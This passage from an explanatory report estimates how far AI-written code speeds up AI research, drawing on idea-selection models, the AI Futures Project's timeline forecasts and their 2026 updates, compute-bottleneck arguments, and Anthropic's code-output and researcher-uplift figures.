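*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* identifies the main difference between Weitzman's and Jones's models as when researchers spend resources. In Weitzman's model, they spend resources on every combination before knowing whether it works. In Jones's, they sort through the combinations without using any resources, then spend them only on the promising ones. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described something similar, saying that useless combinations never entered his mind when he worked. If sorting used resources, progress in Jones's model would slow, because the number of combinations to examine grows faster than any realistic research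 budget.

Most real judgement lies between these extremes. If predicted and true quality both follow normal distributions, the true quality of the idea with the highest prediction is, on average, its predicted quality multiplied by the correlation between the two. The table gives this average in standard deviations above the mean.

| Ideas to choose from | Perfect judgement | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.3 |
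|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from 1,000 ideas to a million adds only half a standard deviation. Raising the correlation to 0.5 while keeping 1,000 ideas would add slightly more.

Poor judgement also removes most of the benefit of a thick tail. Suppose true quality has a Pareto tail with an index of 2, and its correlation with predicted quality is 0.3 after converting both to a normal scale. Increasing the number of ideas from 1,000 to a million then makes the typical chosen idea about 1.5 times as good, compared with 32 times under perfect judgement.

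Laboratories already choose among their ideas, so the gain from a longer list is smaller than it looks. For instance, suppose that the average idea improves efficiency by 1%, with a standard deviation of 1%, and that a laboratory used to build the best-looking of every ten. AI now gives it a million to choose from each time. With perfect judgement, each idea it builds is worth 2.3 times as much as before, which would raise the ceiling at σ = 0 from 1.25 to 2.9. With a correlation of 0.3, the ceiling rises to 2.1. (Adding this gain to the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would count some of it twice, since a positive σ already allows extra ideas to make implementation more productive.)

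Drug discovery has already had a large increase in candidates. According to *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year increased perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s because of new methods. Yet the inflation-adjusted research cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

Scannell and Bosley modeled drug companies selecting candidate drugs by a score that correlates imperfectly with success in patients. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased the share of selected candidates that succeed more than screening ten times as many candidates did. When the correlation was very low, screening even several orders of magnitude more candidates hardly helped. They hypothesize that drug companies gradually ran out of diseases that had good laboratory tests,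 and that the supply of new tests may now be the main limit on research. The model cannot show how much of the rise in drug development costs this explains.

A more recent review, *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery*, also reports that scaling up laboratory screening to several million compounds does little to improve the quality of the results. It describes screening billions of compounds by computer as more promising. The success of that approach should depend on how well the computed scores predict the compounds' effects in patients.

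AI could improve judgement as well as add ideas, for instance by studying every past experiment before ranking the next ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2024) model AI that ranks hypotheses for testing. They describe conditions under which better predictions make success more likely and searches shorter, but they find that much of the potential gain may not appear without significant investment in testing capacity.

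Reasoning cannot supply the result of an experiment that nobody has run, and in this thought experiment people have to run it. Engineers could spend some of their time on small pilot tests to find out which ideas deserve a full build. One reliable test is worth more than several weak ones. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, finding each success requires screening 14 candidates with a single test that has a correlation of 0.9, but 70 candidates with three successive tests that have correlations of 0.6. More of the candidates that pass the three weaker tests are failures. In AI research, small pilots are least reliable for methods whose benefit appears only at large scale.

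### Inventions that save implementation

An AI inventor could also look for methods that are easier to implement. At the ceiling, research effort is proportional to the amount of implementation people complete. If the average method took half as many hours to implement and was just as valuable, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would double from 1.56 to 3.1.

New ideas can remove engineering problems, as Shazeer and colleagues' training penalty did for mixture-of-experts models. An AI with unlimited ideas could search for methods that already suit the available chips and code. The laboratory should rank these ideas by their expected gain per hour of implementation. This might favour many small improvements over a few difficult ones, though the supply of easy, valuable methods is surely limited.

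Tools for implementation could raise the ceiling further. High-level programming languages are an earlier example. If AI designed tools that did half of all implementation without human time, the human-only share would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would rise from 1.56 to 6.25.

People would have to build the tools first, which would delay other work. For example, if a tool occupied the whole staff for three months and then doubled their speed, the laboratory would recover the lost output three months after finishing it. A tool that took three years would be a much worse investment in a field that changes as quickly as AI, because the work it was meant to speed up might no longer exist.

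Tools matter more in software research than in most fields because most of the implementation is software. An AI might design a better coding agent, which people would need to implement only once. If that agent could then do all the remaining implementation, people would no longer be the bottleneck. The low ceiling therefore holds only if there is some implementation that no tool designed by AI and built by people could do.

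### When the ceiling is strict

The figure of 1.25 is exact only if each idea takes a fixed amount of human work and a longer list of ideas does not lead to better choices. A longer list does not help if nobody can judge an idea's quality before building it, because the idea that looks best is then no better on average than one chosen at random. It also does not help if the laboratory's existing ideas are already about as good as ideas can be.

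If the value of ideas has an upper limit, good judgement may raise the ceiling a lot but cannot remove it. For example, if the best possible idea is worth ten times as much as the ones people used to build, perfect selection could raise the ceiling at σ = 0 from 1.25 to at most 12.5. Many efficiency improvements have such a limit, but new network designs and training procedures have no obvious one, so good judgement would be most valuable there.

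## A forecasting model in which coding is automated before research judgement

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a model in which AI takes over coding before it matches the best human judgement about what to try. In between, an AI company has plenty of AI labour to implement ideas but still relies on people to come up with many of them. The model therefore forecasts how fast research would go under that arrangement. In the model, the compute available for experiments limits that speed, a constraint the thought experiment left out.

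*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) marks the stages with two imagined AI systems. The first, the Automated Coder, can replace a company's entire coding staff, in the sense that it uses 5% of the company's computing power to get as much coding done alone as today's human coders would without AI. This is much less than unlimited implementation. The second, the Superhuman AI Researcher, matches the best human researcher in research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, and the company no longer needs human researchers. In the model, AI then improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence.

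To estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, the forecasters extrapolate METR's measurements of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of coding task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. The forecasters guess what horizon an Automated Coder would have, then convert it to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by A. The guess is very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether a horizon of 100 years would be needed.

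### What unlimited coding would achieve

In the model, research effort is research taste T multiplied by experiment throughput X, roughly the rate at which a company gets experiments done:

R = T × X

X = [α C^(ζρ) + (1−α) L^(λρ)]^(1/ρ)

Here, C is experiment compute and L is coding labour, both equal to 1 today. The exponents ζ = 0.65 and λ = 0.5 give each input diminishing returns, so a hundredfold increase in coding labour counts as only a tenfold one. (λ applies here only to coding labour, not to research effort as a whole.) The median ρ is −0.155, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.87 between coding labour and experiment compute, so the two are weak complements.

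With unlimited coding labour, only the term for experiment compute remains:

X → α^(1/ρ) × C^ζ

The weight on compute, α, follows from a guess about this limit. The forecasters' 90% interval for the speed of research with infinite coding labour is 2 to 201 times the present speed, with a geometric midpoint of about 20. At the median ρ, a limit of 20 implies α = 20^(−0.155), or about 0.63, and the ends of the interval imply 0.90 and 0.44. The table uses 0.63 and holds research taste constant.

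| Coding labour | Research speed, same experiment compute | Research speed, ten times the experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.1 | 21 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 89 |

A company would get more from ten times as much experiment compute than from 100 times as much coding labour. The ceiling of 20 is a poor guide to the speed of research in the years after an Automated Coder arrives, because research would stay far below it for a long time. A millionfold increase in coding labour brings research less than a third of the way to 20, and reaching half would take nearly two billion times as much labour.

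The last few coding tasks left to people also make a large difference. The model treats coding as a range of tasks that substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of one third. If AI does 90% of these tasks in unlimited amounts and people divide their time among the rest, coding labour rises 32-fold and research goes 1.8 times as fast. At 99%, coding labour rises 1,000-fold, but research goes only 2.9 times as fast.

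In the AI Futures Model, the automated share reaches 100% because it follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. In the extreme case, the limit is either 2.9 or 20 depending on the curve, and present data can't show which curve is right.

### Human taste and experiment compute

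While people still do the inventing, T depends on them. The model gives human research taste a lognormal distribution, in which each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the median taste. A company's taste is the average over its researchers, or 1.09 times the median if they follow this distribution. If the company could bring everyone up to the 99.9th percentile, research effort would rise 3.4-fold.

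With unlimited coding and fixed experiment compute, research effort can rise 20-fold with the present researchers, or about 68-fold if all of them have top-level research taste. Tenfold more experiment compute would multiply either figure by 4.5.

The ceiling derived earlier for "AI implements and people invent" has a different cause. There, invention and implementation were complements, so human invention alone was enough to limit research. In the AI Futures Model, taste multiplies throughput, which is equivalent to a σ of 1 between them. If experiment compute were also unlimited, research effort would grow without bound even if human taste did not improve.

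Programmers who switch to inventing add nothing in this model, because taste is an average and more inventors of the same quality don't change it. In the earlier derivation, moving everyone to invention raised the ceiling fivefold at s = 0.2. Real companies probably fall in between, because extra inventors can examine more ideas but compete for the same chips. An average also understates the influence of the best researchers if a few of them set the direction for everyone else.

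AI can raise T before it matches the best people. In the model, AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, so average taste rises slowly at first, then quickly once AI has better taste than most of the staff. The period in which people do all the inventing may therefore be short, or may end before coding is fully automated.

### How tightly does compute limit research?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes the most extreme position on research labour. It assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, so even unlimited AI labour would have no effect. The paper adopts this assumption mainly because it is plausible and simplifies the mathematics.

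A more moderate objection uses the same kind of production function as the AI Futures Model. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates the maximum speed of software progress when AI labour is unlimited and compute is fixed. With equal weights on labour and compute, ρ = −0.2 gives a maximum of 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 32 times the present speed. At ρ = −0.4, a value Epoch AI took from American manufacturing, the maximum is about 6 times. Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and across most of that range the maximum is between 2 and 100 times the present speed.

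The weights matter as much as ρ. With the AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.155, equal weights would give a ceiling of 88, and raising the weight on compute from 0.5 to 0.63 lowers the ceiling to 20.

Davidson doubts that the economists' figures apply to AI research, because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could change it by many orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust the calculation, but the true ceiling could be either lower or higher than calculated. Longer-run studies also tend to find that labour and capital substitute for each other more easily, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around whichever input has become abundant. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

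Economic data also measure only the effect of adding workers, not of improving them. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The AI Futures Model already accounts for this, because in it better taste multiplies research effort and is not limited by the ceiling on throughput.

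Davidson also argues that researchers need compute only to run experiments. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of performance. A sceptic can reply that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest models, which grow too. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is strong evidence against the view that labour cannot replace large experiments at all, but weaker evidence against partial complementarity, because research staff grew quickly over the same period and could have made up for some of the shortage.

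Davidson bases the estimate of ρ mainly on which maximum speeds seem plausible. Unlimited AI labour could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. After discussing these possibilities with AI researchers, Davidson finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and so puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This estimate may well be right, but it is inferred from an intuition about the maximum speed, so it is not independent evidence of what that maximum is.

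Within Davidson's range, the exact value makes little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In Forethought's note, compute is therefore more likely to stop self-improvement late than early. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, for the immediate speed-up when AI takes over all of AI research, including research taste.

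Whitfill and Wu based both of their opposite estimates for AI companies on how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. Companies bought far more compute per employee as it became cheaper, which suggests that compute and labour are substitutes. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their scale became more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that compute and labour are complements.

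The data are too limited to establish which reading is correct. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, which undermines the estimate that relies on them. The other estimate also has a problem, because it changed when they controlled for the size of training runs, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

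Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, AI improving its own software cannot produce explosive growth on fixed hardware unless ideas get easier to find as A rises (a negative β in the notation used here). They consider a negative β implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce explosive growth.

### From AI 2027 to later dates

The AI Futures Project's earlier forecast predicted much larger speed-ups. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and Alexander published in April 2025, describes a fictional company that automates most of its research by mid-2027 and makes progress ten times as fast. The forecast behind it used a milestone called the superhuman coder. This is AI that makes a company as productive as if all its coders were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each.

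In the newer model's throughput equation, coders who are 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous would make research about four times as fast, assuming that diminishing returns apply to their number but not their speed. A tenfold speed-up would also require better research taste or more experiment compute.

With the parameters of Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, the older model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the newer one in December 2031. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes the five-year difference to four changes:

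| Change to the forecast | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automatic | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input | 1 year |

The two-year delay comes partly from correcting the older model's mistake about diminishing returns. That model implied that doubling research effort would permanently double the growth rate of A. In fact, growth speeds up only temporarily, which leaves A higher than it would otherwise have been.

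The forecasters had also expected too much from AI that could do only part of the coding. The older model was meant to assign half of the eventual speed-up, on a logarithmic scale, to AI that was halfway to a superhuman coder in orders of magnitude of effective compute. A programming error raised the intermediate values further and accounts for about half of the excess. The newer model's lower values are more plausible if coding tasks are complements, because automating most of them then brings only a small gain while people still do the rest.

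Early results supported the lower estimates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. The speed-up of research by AI was only 17% of what they had predicted.

### Where the forecasters disagree

Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same equations with different parameters, then adjust the results by judgement. In December 2025 Lifland moved the model's median date for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for errors in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo moved the date from 2029 to 2030 and predicted that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in 2031. Kokotajlo's intuition was that an Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, given how much AI had improved in the previous five.

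The dates are sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon trend. Both forecasters prefer a curve that rises faster than an exponential, because AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. A plain exponential moves Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034, or only to 2030 if the horizon doubles at the faster pace of recent models, about every four months.

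Kokotajlo and Lifland also differ about what happens after coding is automated. In the model, an early Automated Coder tends to be followed by a fast rise to superintelligence, because the same parameters speed up both. Kokotajlo is unsure about this and suspects a late Automated Coder could lead to an extremely fast rise, because companies would have accumulated so many chips by then. Lifland thinks the model somewhat understates the chance of a fast rise, partly because companies with abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs less compute for experiments, which would weaken the compute bottleneck.

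In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, changed the dates only slightly but adopted coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, as the preferred way to forecast the milestone. This is an improvement on using time horizons, because nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need before a company could do without its engineers.

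### The November 2026 update

Three months later the forecasters sharply shortened their timelines. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

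In the throughput equation with α = 0.63, making research 1.7 times as fast requires about 22 times as much coding labour if taste and experiment compute stay the same. If part of overall progress comes from growth in training compute that AI did not speed up, software research must have sped up by more than a factor of 1.7.

All the update's authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Before the update, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

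| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that researchers report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from a small and unusual part of the model's range. In the typical run that Lifland and colleagues kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Part of the acceleration in these runs therefore comes from AI taking over some invention, and the period when coding is plentiful but taste is purely human is already ending. The date is later if the runs must also match a smaller acceleration in May 2026. When a model gives an observation so little probability, its structure may be wrong,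 and selecting the runs that happen to fit would not correct that. The forecasters looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

The other methods extend recent trends, so they cannot reveal a ceiling that has not yet started to slow progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, if unlimited coding can make research at most 20 times as fast, a company whose research is now 1.7 times as fast would notice little more than gradually diminishing returns to coding labour.

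*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) suggests that growth in experiment compute is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. The AI Futures Model's own equation makes this plausible, since about 3.8 times as much experiment compute would have the same effect as the 22-fold increase in coding labour. If compute explains much of the acceleration, AI has contributed less than 1.7, and further progress depends more on how quickly Anthropic can get chips.

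The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic may have scaled up training models to reason step by step later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced such models, and nobody attributed that to AI coding agents, which were still weak. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, and each company has had only one such jump. If the explanation is right, Anthropic's acceleration is a poor basis for extrapolating how much AI speeds up research.

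In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli objects more strongly to the forecast that AI will soon surpass experts in every field. METR's evidence concerns only AI research. Progress in other fields may depend on data that companies have not yet collected, and even a perfect AI researcher could not supply that data by writing better code.

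## Code output and research speed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic is the closest real example of a company where AI implements and people invent. From 2021 to 2024 its staff merged a roughly constant amount of code per person per day. Output then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

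Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Research has sped up much less than code output. Part of the gap may come from code that is worth little, and the rest from a human bottleneck, since even good code is worth less when people can't think of enough to do with it.

### From code output to researcher uplift

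Kwa worked out what eight times as much code implies about researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output. An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast. (Having twice as many researchers would be less useful if λ is below 1.)

The calculation uses the production function from earlier, with code as implementation M and all other research work as invention I. The match is loose, since Kwa's non-coding work also includes writing and talking to colleagues. Kwa assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Before AI, they spent half their time coding (s = 0.5), which is roughly the median answer among people Kwa asked. At σ = 1, the uplift U is then:

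U = M^(1−s) = 8^0.5 = 2.83

For other values of σ, it also matters how much faster AI has made each hour of coding. If that factor is g, then:

U = [s + (1−s) g^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

M and g differ because people change how much time they spend on coding. Setting M to 8 and solving both equations gives Kwa's results:

| σ | Coding speed per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
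|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel. If σ is low, researchers respond to faster coding by moving to other work, so coding must have become extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. The extra code is worth little, but they gain a lot of time for other work. If σ is high, they move into coding, so a smaller speedup explains the same output, and the extra code is worth more.

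The cancellation depends on the number 8. Near σ = 1, a small change in σ changes the logarithm of the uplift by approximately:

s(1−s) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (change in σ)

The bracket is zero when M = e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happened to be close to that.

An eightfold rise in code output also rules out σ = 0, at least if researchers really spent half their time coding. At σ = 0, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so useful code cannot grow faster than research as a whole. Even if coding became instant, researchers would have only twice as much time for the other work, so research and useful code could at most double. More generally, the limit is a factor of 1/s, where s is the share of researchers' time that went to non-coding work, so σ = 0 would be possible if s had been less than an eighth.

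Kwa goes further and puts σ at 0.5 or more, since a lower value would require coding to be over 23 times as fast per hour and to take less than 17% of researchers' time. This is some of the best available evidence on σ inside an AI company, but it is indirect. A record of how researchers spend their hours would be much better. If they still spend about half their time coding, σ is close to 1.

The share of time spent coding matters more than σ. With s = 0.2, eightfold output implies an uplift of about 5.3 instead of 2.8.

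### Forty-five times as much code

In October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that according to an amended version of the filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as the average for 2024, and Claude wrote over 90% of the code in September.

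With M = 45 and s = 0.5, Kwa's equations no longer give nearly the same answer for every σ:

| σ | Coding speed per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 116 | 19% | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 | none |
| 2 | 23 | 96% | 12.2 | none |

The uplift is now about 40 times as sensitive to σ as it was at M = 8. If σ is 0.5, Anthropic's researchers are already at 92% of the ceiling for a company where AI implements and people invent, so unlimited coding would raise their output by only another 9%. If σ is 1, doubling the amount of code again would raise their output by 41%.

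The row for σ = 0.5 looks implausible. It requires coding to be 550 times as fast and to take only 4% of Anthropic engineers' time, including the time they spend directing Claude and reviewing its work. If coding still takes at least 17% of their time, the threshold Kwa used, σ must be at least 0.68 and the uplift at least 4.8. However, this reasoning assumes that the new code is as valuable per line as the old.

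The two figures also measure different things. Kwa's eightfold increase is in code merged per active contributor, which Anthropic defines as anyone who wrote code in the previous twelve months. The later figure is for code contributed per engineer. If many active contributors aren't engineers and write code only occasionally, including them lowers the average. The choice of baseline matters less, because output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024.

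If the measures were the same, output would have risen 5.6-fold in one quarter, after rising 1.4-fold in the quarter before. Some of that jump could be real, since Anthropic's models improved over the summer, but the measures differ, so the two numbers shouldn't be read as points on one curve.

Claude's share of the code is a weak indicator of how much total output has grown. If people still write as much code by hand as they did in 2024, Claude must write 88% of the code for output to be 8 times the 2024 level, and 98% for it to be 45 times that level. These percentages fit the published shares of "more than 80%" in May and "over 90%" in September, but they differ by only ten percentage points even though output differs more than fivefold.

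### Code that adds little to research

AI may use more lines than people to do the same thing. In METR's first trial with software developers, ten people completed some tasks with AI and others without it, and wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and, at σ = 1, the uplift to 2.1.

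Verbosity probably doesn't explain most of the growth. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and Kwa has the impression that later models were not much wordier. But verbosity may rise with speed, because people who no longer have time to read the code have less reason to keep it short.

People also use AI to write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include writing a program to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's whole statistical method for one check. Some of this work is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes helped customers but did not directly make the next model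 more efficient. If Anthropic's product engineers gained more from AI than its researchers did, a company-wide average overstates the uplift in research.

To allow for low-value code, Kwa divides coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that AI speeds up high-stakes work much less. In one version, each kind made up half of coding before AI. If output is eight times as high, low-stakes coding is 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding is 2.8 times as fast. These assumptions lower the uplift from 2.83 to 2.49 with eightfold output, and from 6.7 to 4.5 with 45-fold output.

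Researchers may also spend too much time coding because it has become more fun or because their company encourages it. The model estimates the value of code from the time they spend on it, so it would then overestimate both σ and the uplift. Kwa expects this error to grow as uplift grows.

An average can also be misleading. If half the staff produce 15 times as much code as before and the other half produce the same amount as before, the average multiple is 8. But at σ = 1 the average uplift is only 2.4, because each additional line adds less than the one before.

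Kwa's best guess is that an eightfold increase in code output corresponds to an uplift of about 2.5. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single number. If AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold, and the uplift is about 1.6. This objection is serious because neither assumption is extreme. A 2.5-fold increase is also only just above the twofold limit beyond which σ = 0 is ruled out.

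### Asking researchers and timing them

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how AI affected their output. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

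Faster coding alone cannot explain a fourfold uplift. Code output in that quarter was 5.8 times its old level, which implies an uplift of 2.4 at σ = 1. For an uplift of 4, researchers would also have to do everything else nearly three times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view at the time that AI was mainly helping with execution, so the respondents probably overestimated the uplift.

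Developers have misjudged the effect of AI before. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source maintainers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is now out of date, because the tools were far weaker than those of 2026. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had also taken part in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included a slowdown.

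METR considers these estimates unreliable, partly because AI had become more useful. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most, so the measured speed-up was probably smaller than the real one.

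Recruitment was also harder because METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants never finished the tasks they had to do without AI. Others could not say how long a task had taken because they ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent ran.

Even a better trial of this kind would show only how long people take to finish a given task. Research speed also depends on how useful the task is and whether people chose the right one.

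### Why research speeds up less than researchers

Even a correct figure for researcher uplift would exceed the speed-up in research as a whole, because research also needs experiment compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

If compute is fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 doubles its speed. For 45-fold code output, the formula gives 2.05 if σ is 0.5 and 2.8 if σ is 1. The weights are one person's estimate, and the formula assumes that labour and compute are neither strong complements nor strong substitutes.

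This helps explain how Kwa could estimate an uplift above 2 while Anthropic reported less than a doubling. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that AI was "well short" of causing a lasting doubling in the pace of its progress. According to *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026), the company reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it still did not believe that research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

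Kwa doesn't find this very reassuring. Anthropic treats a doubling due to AI as a warning threshold, but its compute is growing too, and that growth does not count towards the threshold. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, the formula implies that research would be 5.1 times as fast by the time Anthropic crossed the threshold. (Progress would rise less than this over time, because ideas get harder to find.)

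The formula can also be used to estimate the increase in useful code from the speedup in progress. The AI Futures Project inferred that by November 2026 AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. With compute fixed, that requires a researcher uplift of 2.6. At s = 0.5, this uplift corresponds to about seven times as much useful code whether σ is 0.5 or 1, because σ has little effect near that value. Measured code output had risen 45-fold. If the two figures are comparable, useful code amounts to only about 15% of measured output.

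A low σ could explain part of the gap instead. If all of the 45-fold growth in code is useful, σ = 0.5 gives a speed-up of 2.05, which is close to 1.7. At σ = 1 the speed-up is 2.8, which is hard to reconcile with METR's assessment. METR's plausible range for Anthropic's total acceleration goes up to 3, and if AI caused 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, AI's part would be at most 2.4. The data therefore suggest that either much of the code is worth little or human invention is already a tight bottleneck, but they can't show which. Even if code output kept growing while progress stopped accelerating, that wouldn't settle the question, because worthless code would have the same effect.

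Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence for the acceleration. METR was free to state its main conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to instead publish the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the division of research spending between people, data and computing, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also estimate that, for progress to keep accelerating by itself, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model capability, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Gains reported by engineers suggest that the figure has been about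 9% since coding agents appeared. That estimate dates from September 2026, depends on reports of uplift like those discussed above, and has been rising.

### Execution and judgement

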